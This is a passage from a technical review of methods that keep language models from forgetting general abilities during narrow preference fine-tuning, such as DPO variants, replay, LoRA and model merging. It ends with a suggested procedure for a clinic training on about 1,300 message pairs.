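On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 44.3% after SFT, 35.4% after SFT and plain DPO, and 49.3% with the new method in place of DPO. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the scores were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. The improvement is relevant because plain DPO lowered both models' scores on this narrow task. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the nested structure and how much from the ordinary likelihood push inside it. Jian and colleagues also suggest that dividing training between the original weights and adapters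 reduces catastrophic forgetting. Their main experiments didn't test this after narrow training, since they measured only mathematics and win rates on UltraFeedback.

### Replacing the KL divergence

The KL penalty itself may encourage displacement. Pipano and colleagues consider penalties of the form

Σ π₀(y|x) × f(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t log t. The DPO loss keeps its shape, with β times the slope f′(t) as the implicit reward. They derive two conditions on f. Its slope must fall to minus infinity as t approaches zero, or the DPO derivation fails. And its lowest point must be at t = 1 or above, because DPO's loss is the same as if the penalty covered only the answers in the dataset. For t log t, the lowest point is at t = 0.37, so such a penalty is smallest when those answers have lost almost two thirds of their probability. Pipano and colleagues prove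 that the second condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

One tested remedy, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, where t is an answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. Its implicit reward is β(log t)/t, so β in effect grows as an answer becomes less likely. If a chosen answer falls to a tenth of its starting probability, SquaredPO pushes it up 33 times as strongly as DPO does, apart from the shared factor σ(−m). SquaredPO needs no extra hyperparameter or model.

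Over four epochs of training on Reddit summaries, SquaredPO's win rate against the original model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, whereas DPO's ended at 34.7%. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 4.2% kept losing it in every later epoch under SquaredPO, compared with nearly all under DPO.

SquaredPO was certainly more stable, but its 51% win rate is about what an untrained copy of the model would get. DPO and SquaredPO both used β = 0.01, which restrains SquaredPO far more. To reach a margin of 0.7 by lowering only the rejected answer's probability, DPO has to make that answer about 10³⁰ times less likely, while SquaredPO has to make it only 22 times less likely. SquaredPO also gives the model no incentive to make a chosen answer more than 2.7 times as likely as it was before training, because (log t)/t, where t is the ratio of the new probability to the old, peaks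 there. A comparison with DPO at a much higher β would show whether the new divergence does more than limit training.

On general chat, SquaredPO and DPO performed almost identically after one epoch, with length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 29.2% and 29.6%. This is one of the few tests of other abilities after narrow training, but it covers only the first epoch, before DPO's summaries got worse, and not the later epochs, where a protective loss would matter most.

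### Caution about answers the data don't cover

χ²-regularised preference optimisation (χPO) adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the KL one. Its implicit reward is β(t + log t) instead of DPO's β log t. The extra t makes large increases in probability much harder to justify. Suppose the learned reward puts one answer a point above another that has kept its starting probability. At β = 0.1, DPO's ideal policy makes the better answer 22,000 times as likely as before, and χPO's makes it 8.8 times as likely. An error in the reward therefore does less harm.

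The theoretical advantage concerns coverage. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, explain it with a measure that, for one prompt, is

C = Σ π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x),

where π_data is the distribution that wrote the answers in the dataset. If a good policy always gives an answer that makes up 20% of the data, C is 5. For a policy that always gives an answer making up 0.1% of the data, C is 1,000. The error bound for χPO depends on C for the good policy, while DPO's depends on the worst C of any policy. DPO with an SFT term has a guarantee of the same kind as χPO's.

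Both guarantees require the developer to know roughly which distribution the answers came from. χPO assumes they came from the reference model. That assumption is wrong when GPT-4 or a physician wrote them, and Barla and colleagues show what can happen then in a simulation with three possible answers. The best answer made up 93% of the data, but the reference model gave it a probability of only 0.025%. χPO treated its high reward as unreliable and chose a worse answer. When the reference model matched the data, χPO beat DPO.

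Their own method, PEPO, instead favours tokens that several adapters agree on. It splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains one LoRA adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. During generation, each token gets the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two adapters give three tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the combined probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first token is the most likely under the first adapter, but it ends up at 0.2 because the second adapter gives it only 0.1.

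Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on general requests, taking each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's rose and then dropped. In the third column, the SFT term covered both chosen and rejected answers because Barla and colleagues wanted to approximate the distribution of answers in the whole dataset, so that column is a poor test of adding a likelihood term on chosen answers alone. All these results come from a single seed. On Pipano and colleagues' narrower Reddit data, χPO's win rate fell from 51.2% after one epoch to 48.3% after four, a much smaller decline than DPO's.

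PEPO uses little extra memory, since the adapters share one frozen model, but every token requires a pass through each adapter. The result is a combination of models rather than one set of weights, so a developer can't train it further. On the same kind of processor, an evaluation took about 75 minutes with the version that works token by token and about 80 hours with an exact version that combines whole answers.

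Splitting the data is unlikely to help a clinic with 1,300 pairs. Splitting UltraFeedback into two or three parts leaves 20,000 to 30,000 pairs in each, yet going beyond two parts still lowered win rates for both 7-billion-parameter models. Three parts of the clinic's data would have about 433 pairs each. In Barla and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the average squared error grows with the square of the number of parts, so using three parts instead of one raises it ninefold.

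The guarantee also requires too many adapters for so little data. The number needed is 3.5 × log(prompts × answers² / δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,300 messages, three possible labels and δ = 0.05, that is 44 adapters, each trained on about 30 messages. The analysis also treats every prompt separately and relies on several judgements of each, while the clinic has only one per message. Barla and colleagues suggest trying overlapping parts, which would waste less data, but the guarantee assumes that the parts don't overlap.

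### Preparing a model before someone adapts it

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change an earlier stage of training. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), tries to give a model behaviour that will survive whatever ordinary fine-tuning comes later. It chooses the policy π that maximises

min over Q of [average reward of Q] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

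where Q is any policy whose average KL(Q ‖ π) is at most ρ. The set of such policies is the "KL ball" around π, and the minimum is the worst result that later training within it could produce. Because the limit is an average over prompts, Q may change a great deal on some prompts if it stays close to π on the others.

Nobody can search every Q, but the minimum has a simple equivalent. For a suitable λ, and apart from a constant, it is

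−λ log(average of e^(−reward/λ)),

taken over π's own answers. This quantity penalises occasional bad answers heavily. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 it scores only 0.45, against 0.8 for the first. A small drift could make its rare failures common.

FRPO modifies GRPO and needs almost no extra computation. It weights each answer by e^(−A/λ), where A is the answer's reward minus the group's average. With λ = 0.2, an answer 0.2 below average gets 7.4 times the weight of one 0.2 above. A useful starting value for λ is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ). In the safety experiments, this formula gave values from 0.09 to 0.35, and 0.2 worked best.

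In those experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B assistants on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, models prepared with FRPO refused more harmful requests than models prepared with GRPO. The GRPO models had the higher safety reward while they were still very close to their starting point, so FRPO does slightly worse if later training changes the model very little.

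In a second experiment with clearer results, the researchers used GRPO and FRPO to train versions of a mathematics model to about 73% on a set of competition problems, then gave them supervised training on 25,000 programming examples. The GRPO version's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, and the best FRPO version's fell to 64.5%. Both scored about 62% on programming, so FRPO's better retention didn't come from learning less programming. With other values of λ, FRPO's final mathematics score ranged from 44.5% to 63.1%.

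FRPO protects little beyond the behaviour it rewards. After learning school mathematics, the safety-trained Mistral models both scored 24.4% on programming, down from 32.3% for GRPO and 31.1% for FRPO. Their MMLU scores were within 0.1 points of each other, and their IFEval scores were 38.0% for GRPO and 37.0% for FRPO. The assistant's developer is also better placed to use FRPO than the clinic. The clinic could run its own FRPO stage first, but it would need a reliable reward for each ability it wanted to protect.

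Sabbaghi and colleagues also looked for the point at which fine-tuning ruins a model. They trained safety-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on school mathematics, with and without LoRA, at several learning rates. The models' helpfulness reward fell as they moved away from their starting points and nearly collapsed in all of them at a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token. Another 48 runs with Mistral showed the same limit. For a 300-token reply, that limit is a total divergence of about 90.

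The 0.3 threshold is useful as a warning, but a lower value doesn't mean that a model is safe. Refusals weakened well before divergence reached 0.3, and most runs fell between 0.02 and 0.3. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the threshold may differ for DPO, and it will depend on the prompts used to measure divergence.

### How closely the tests match narrow training

Among these methods, only FRPO has results for knowledge, instruction-following and programming after narrow training, and they show no general protection against forgetting. Tests of the DPO variants mostly used broad data and chat responses judged by a model. Such tests can show that a loss trains a better assistant, but not that it prevents a specialist model from forgetting.

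| Remedy | Training data in the tests | Abilities tested beyond the training task |
|---|---|---|
| IPO and ε-DPO | Broad (UltraFeedback; also HH-RLHF for ε-DPO) | General chat |
| DPO-Shift | Broad (UltraFeedback, Capybara) | General chat |
| Stable Preference Optimization | Narrow (school mathematics) and broad (UltraFeedback) | None after the narrow training |
| SquaredPO | Narrow (Reddit summaries) | General chat, after one epoch |
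| χPO | Narrow (Reddit summaries) and broad (UltraFeedback) | General chat |
| PEPO and DPO with an SFT term | Broad (UltraFeedback) | General chat |
| FRPO | Narrow (safety prompts, mathematics) | Knowledge, instruction-following, programming |

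## Tests of remedies that mix data or constrain the weights

A developer can try to protect a model's French and arithmetic by adding examples of both to the training data, or by restricting how the weights can change. A new loss function on patient messages does not directly protect these skills, because the messages contain no French or arithmetic.

OpenAI tried adding data when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers strongly preferred the model's answers after SFT and then PPO to GPT-3's. But PPO also lowered scores on public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (commonsense) and French-to-English translation. The team called this loss an "alignment tax".

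Their remedy, PPO-ptx, keeps some pretraining going during PPO. It maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z).

The first average covers the policy's answers y to training prompts x, as in ordinary PPO. The second covers passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the policy must also keep predicting ordinary text well. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy generated.

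PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all four benchmarks, and labellers liked its answers about as much as plain PPO's. Its HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, while its SQuAD, DROP and translation scores stayed below. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, worked less well. Even 100 times the usual value did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. The KL penalty applies only on the training prompts. InstructGPT's prompts were broad and included about 31,000 requests from users of OpenAI's service. A narrow dataset would leave even more kinds of prompt without a penalty.

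### Replay without the original data

A clinic can't copy PPO-ptx exactly, because the developers of open models seldom publish their training data. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested a substitute in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They mixed passages from a public web collection into the training and added a KL penalty towards the original model. The training was supervised, so their results bear only indirectly on DPO, but the datasets were narrow and small, each with 1,000 examples of a single task, such as writing headlines or simplifying text.

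They trained Qwen 2.5 assistants of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA, using seven seeds per setting. The table shows the average loss on six general benchmarks, including IFEval and MMLU, followed by the gain on the new task. They measured the gain with BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The score was about 81 before training. A negative loss means that the benchmark average improved slightly.

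| Web passages per training example | No KL penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| 1 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.2 / 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

Mixing in one web passage per example removed about two thirds of the forgetting and had almost no effect on the new task. Using seven passages did little better and required about four times as much computation. Combining one passage with the weakest KL penalty reduced forgetting from 15.4 points to 2.8 and kept the whole gain on the new task. Eliminating the rest required a stronger penalty, which reduced the gain by about 40%. With LoRA, the KL penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model, because the frozen weights already serve as the reference.

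Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that the model had generated itself, but the text was too repetitive to help much. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, had more success by starting from real prompts. Their models learned eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples each. After each task, the current model answered prompts from the earlier ones, a program scored the answers, and the best went into the training data for the next task. A budget of 1% allowed only 50 replayed answers across all earlier tasks.

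With Qwen 2.5 7B, backward transfer was −13.9 points without replay. Replaying the original reference answers at a 1% budget improved it to −4.3, and replaying the model's own answers improved it to −2.3. At a 10% budget, the figures were −1.4 and −0.7. The quality of the answers mattered as much as their source. When Chen and colleagues replayed the model's lowest-scoring answers instead, backward transfer was −3.5 at the 10% budget, worse than with reference answers. Scoring answers by the model's own confidence worked almost as well on average but let through arithmetic mistakes that the model was confident about.

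Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives final accuracies of 65.5% for on-policy replay and 62.6% for ordinary replay at the 1% budget, but its scores for the eight tasks average 66.1% and 65.5% respectively. The results for Qwen 3 8B are also strangely regular. Under ordinary replay, six of its eight task scores are exactly 0.40 points above Qwen 2.5's, and under on-policy replay, five are exactly 2.08 points above. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce such a pattern, so the second model adds little confirmation. This study, too, used only supervised training, and it measured retention only on the tasks it replayed.

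### Replay during preference training

*Style-Debiased DPO* used replay in the preference stage. It first taught a model new facts by continued pretraining on documents, then used DPO to help the model recall them. Each chosen answer was a reference answer, and each rejected answer came from the model. In the first experiment, on questions about stories, a judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct, so plain DPO would have taught the model mainly to change its style. The method reverses the preference in those pairs and weights them so that the opposing effects on style cancel out at the start of training.

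The researchers say that half of the preference data was general pairs, added to prevent forgetting. The actual share was 45% (43,835 general pairs and 52,582 about the stories). A second experiment, on facts that change over time, combined the same general pairs with 387,287 specialist pairs, which made the general share 10%.

The preference stage lowered the average of six general benchmarks by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second. Continued pretraining had already lowered it by 6.3 and 7.2 points, although that stage too included 10% replay. An appendix gives a loss closer to 1.5 points from preference training on the stories, apparently under different test conditions. Some individual benchmarks changed more than these averages. In the second experiment, for example, the preference stage lowered the GSM8K score by 4.4 points.

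Every run included the replayed pairs, so their contribution is unknown. The low learning rate and DPO's constraint keeping the model close to the reference model could explain the small losses equally well. The datasets were narrow but large, so replay during DPO on a few thousand pairs remains untested.

### Training on examples and preferences together

Developers who have both example answers and preference pairs usually train a model on one and then the other. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that the model gradually forgets what it learned in the first stage during the second. They prove that for some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. The proof covers a simplified model and specially constructed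 data, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

Their simplest alternative, ALRIGHT, randomly picks one loss for each update, using the DPO loss with probability λ and the SFT loss otherwise. On average, the updates follow the weighted sum of the two losses, but they need less memory because only one loss is computed at a time. A second version, MAXRIGHT, measures how far each loss is from the best value reached by training on it separately, weights the two gaps, and updates on the loss with the larger one.

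Fernando and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA on general instructions and HH-RLHF preferences, testing three balances between the two objectives. Sequential training won 57% to 66% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, while ALRIGHT won 86% to 88%. Their MMLU scores differed by less than 3 points, with sequential training slightly ahead at one of the three balances. Computing the weighted sum of the objectives directly gave similar quality but took up to 58% longer.

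These data were broad, and the theorem puts DPO first and SFT second, the reverse of the usual order. Joint training also protects only what its two datasets contain. For the clinic, alternating between physicians' example replies and physicians' preferences would not preserve the model's French. Alternating DPO on patient messages with SFT on general examples might preserve it, and would closely resemble PPO-ptx, but nobody in these studies tried this on a narrow dataset.

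### LoRA and model merging

LoRA can cause forgetting even though it trains few parameters. The 15.4-point loss in Riemer and colleagues' experiments occurred with adapters that had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the models. LoRA's update, the product BA, can alter every entry of the matrix it modifies. Forgetting grew with model size, from 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.9 at 14 billion. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on the general benchmarks than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did before training.

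Model merging repairs the weights after training. Its simplest form, linear averaging, uses

W₀ + w(W₁ − W₀),

where W₀ holds the original weights, W₁ the trained ones, and w is a number from 0 to 1. With a LoRA adapter, this just means multiplying BA by w, so a developer can try several values without training again.

Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared averaging with a range of other remedies for forgetting after preference training. Averaging, though simple, gave one of the best trade-offs between reward and retained benchmark scores. They improved on it by letting w vary between layers.

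A rough calculation suggests why averaging can be a good tradeoff. For a small change in the weights, the gain on the new task is roughly proportional to the change, while the KL divergence from the original model is proportional to the square of the change. Setting w to 0.5 would then keep half the gain and a quarter of the divergence. But stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate also makes the change smaller, so merging is worth a separate step only if it works better than those methods.

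### Rotating the weights and resetting them

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduces RoPO, which restricts the kind of change DPO can make. Each weight matrix can be read as a set of vectors, one per neuron, and RoPO is based on the assumption that the angles between these vectors hold much of the model's knowledge. Hyperspherical energy, which summarises these angles, is the sum of one divided by the distance between each pair of vectors, after all are scaled to length one. Two vectors at right angles contribute 0.7 and two that are 10° apart contribute 5.7, so the energy rises as the vectors point in more similar directions.

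DPO changed this energy more at lower values of β. RoPO keeps it constant by rotating all the vectors in a matrix together, which preserves the angles between them. Training can also stretch or shrink each vector. RoPO builds the rotation from many small rotations, each turning two coordinates by a trainable angle. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 12,000 trainable parameters this way, compared with 131,000 for LoRA at rank 16.

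To test retention, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, then on general data. Accuracy on the questions was 85.0% before the general training. Afterward it was 83.8% with full DPO, 85.0% with DPO using LoRA and 85.4% with RoPO. LoRA prevented nearly all of a small loss, and RoPO's further advantage of less than half a point may be noise, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The test also reverses the clinic's situation, because the model had to retain a narrow skill through general training.

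Yang and colleagues report clearer gains in chat quality, but they multiply each model's win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's average answer length to the model's. On AlpacaEval 2 with a Mistral model, RoPO scored 13.0 and DPO 10.2. Without this adjustment, the two win rates are almost equal, so RoPO's answers there were similar in quality to DPO's but about a quarter shorter.

*Sample-Efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) introduced LoRR (unrelated to LoRA), another weight-based remedy, for training repeatedly on little data. A network that trains many times on the same examples can overfit the earliest ones and then learn poorly from the rest. LoRR makes many passes over each batch of preference data but periodically resets the network to reduce this early bias. It also adds an SFT loss. LoRR improved several preference methods on mathematics and general reasoning, which suggests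 that it helps models learn more from limited data. Those tests don't show whether it preserves abilities outside the training field. Resetting the network towards its original weights should undo some drift, but this is an inference.

### CapTrack's less favourable results

CapTrack provides the broadest test of these remedies. Thede and colleagues compared each remedy on three assistants of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using the suite's tests of knowledge, behaviour and instruction-following.

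The first test replaced the legal training mixtures with equally large samples from Tülu 3, a general collection. Models trained on the general data forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning, lost slightly more of their ability to follow instructions, and got worse at refusing unsafe requests. But they were less sensitive to rewording, gave answers that stayed more complete, and were better at producing a required format.

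They also removed the general examples that normally made up half of the supervised mixture and 60% of the DPO mixture. The effect again varied by model, method and ability. In some cases, including these examples (replay) increased forgetting, particularly in default behaviour and instruction-following. Developers therefore can't assume that adding general data will make training safer overall.

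The merging tests focused on supervised training, which had done the most damage, and used TIES. This method keeps only the largest changes to the weights, here the top 10%, and adds them back at a chosen strength. Keeping more of the trained model improved results on legal tasks but worsened forgetting. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B also included linear averaging and DARE, which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. The trade-off differed slightly between methods, but none removed it.

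Merging after DPO followed the same pattern, though only the Llama model was tested. The most promising variant merged the supervised model with the original and then applied DPO, which recovered part of the lost legal performance and kept some of the retention.

LoRA showed the same trade-off as merging. Higher ranks increased both legal skill and forgetting, as did raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at ranks of 8, 16 and 32. Thede and colleagues conclude that both remedies reduce forgetting only by limiting what the model learns. Their curves support this, but don't compare merging with stopping training earlier at the same level of legal skill, so they don't show which of the two causes less forgetting.

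### Why the replay results differ

Part of the contrast with Riemer and colleagues probably arises because their training caused more avoidable forgetting. They trained LoRA adapters at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten to a hundred times the rates in the CapTrack tests of LoRA, and the general score fell by a quarter. Their weakest KL penalty removed almost half of that loss without reducing the gain on the task, so much of the forgetting was not needed to learn it. Gentler training leaves less avoidable forgetting for replay to prevent.

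The replayed data also differed. In the on-policy study, the replayed answers were the model's own best answers to the same tasks that the final test measured. CapTrack's general examples came from public datasets, whose answers may differ from the assistant's in length or format, so training on them can change the default behaviours that CapTrack measures. Paramkusham's attempt to protect refusals with HH-RLHF answers failed for a similar reason, since few of those answers were refusals.

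The amount of training also differed. Riemer and colleagues added web text to a fixed set of task examples, while Thede and colleagues held the overall training budget constant. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### A procedure for a few thousand pairs

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole. Studies support individual steps, often with larger datasets. The figures are meant for the clinic's 1,300 messages.

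1. Hold out 200 messages for choosing settings and another 200 for a final test, keeping all pairs that share a message in the same group. At 75% accuracy, 200 messages give a standard error of about 3 points, so only a substantial gain will be visible. The split is inferred from ordinary statistics. Also read a sample of the rejected answers, since pairs in which both answers are right mostly teach style. *Style-Debiased DPO* tested this danger directly. On its questions about changing facts, where 85% of rejected answers were right, plain DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%.

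2. Before training, run the general tests twice on the unchanged assistant to measure their noise. A reasonable set would be IFEval, school mathematics in English and in the patients' other languages, a set of dangerous requests, some scripted conversations of several turns, and average answer length. Published audits found losses in all these areas after narrow or specialist training. The selection itself is an inference, and a team should add requests from its own daily use.

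3. Start with DPO and LoRA on the finished assistant, for one pass, and try several learning rates. DPO forgot less than SFT in a matched test on large mixtures, but its advantage on a few thousand narrow pairs is inferred. Lower learning rates have direct support. In the story experiment, which used full fine-tuning, accuracy ended 6.1 points below its peak at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 points below at half that rate. LoRA usually needs higher rates, so these values won't carry over.

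4. Save about ten checkpoints during the pass and judge the answers each one writes to the first held-out group. Stop when quality has not improved for two or three checkpoints, or when a general score has fallen by more than a limit set in advance, such as twice the standard error of the paired difference. Experiments on larger datasets confirm that quality can peak well before the end of one pass. The exact stopping rule is inferred.

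5. Use three seeds to compare settings and five for the chosen one. The best checkpoints of three story runs scored 59.2%, 59.9% and 56.6%, so a single run can easily mislead. The need for repetition is therefore tested, but the numbers three and five are a compromise with cost. Five runs will still usually miss a rare collapse.

6. If too much general ability has gone, first multiply the adapter by 0.75 or 0.5 and test again. The CapTrack experiments support this as a way to trade gain for retention, including after DPO on one model. If the remaining gain is too small, retrain with some general pairs, using checked answers from the original assistant and including refusals if those have weakened. Replay of this kind has support only from supervised training, so its use with DPO is inferred. A team that runs an SFT stage first has direct evidence for combining replay with a weak KL penalty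 there.

7. Choose one checkpoint, then run the second held-out group and all the general tests on it. This matters even if the average over seeds looks good, because the clinic will use that particular model and not the average. If its gain is within the noise, keep the original assistant. This last rule is also an inference, but following it costs only the training already done.
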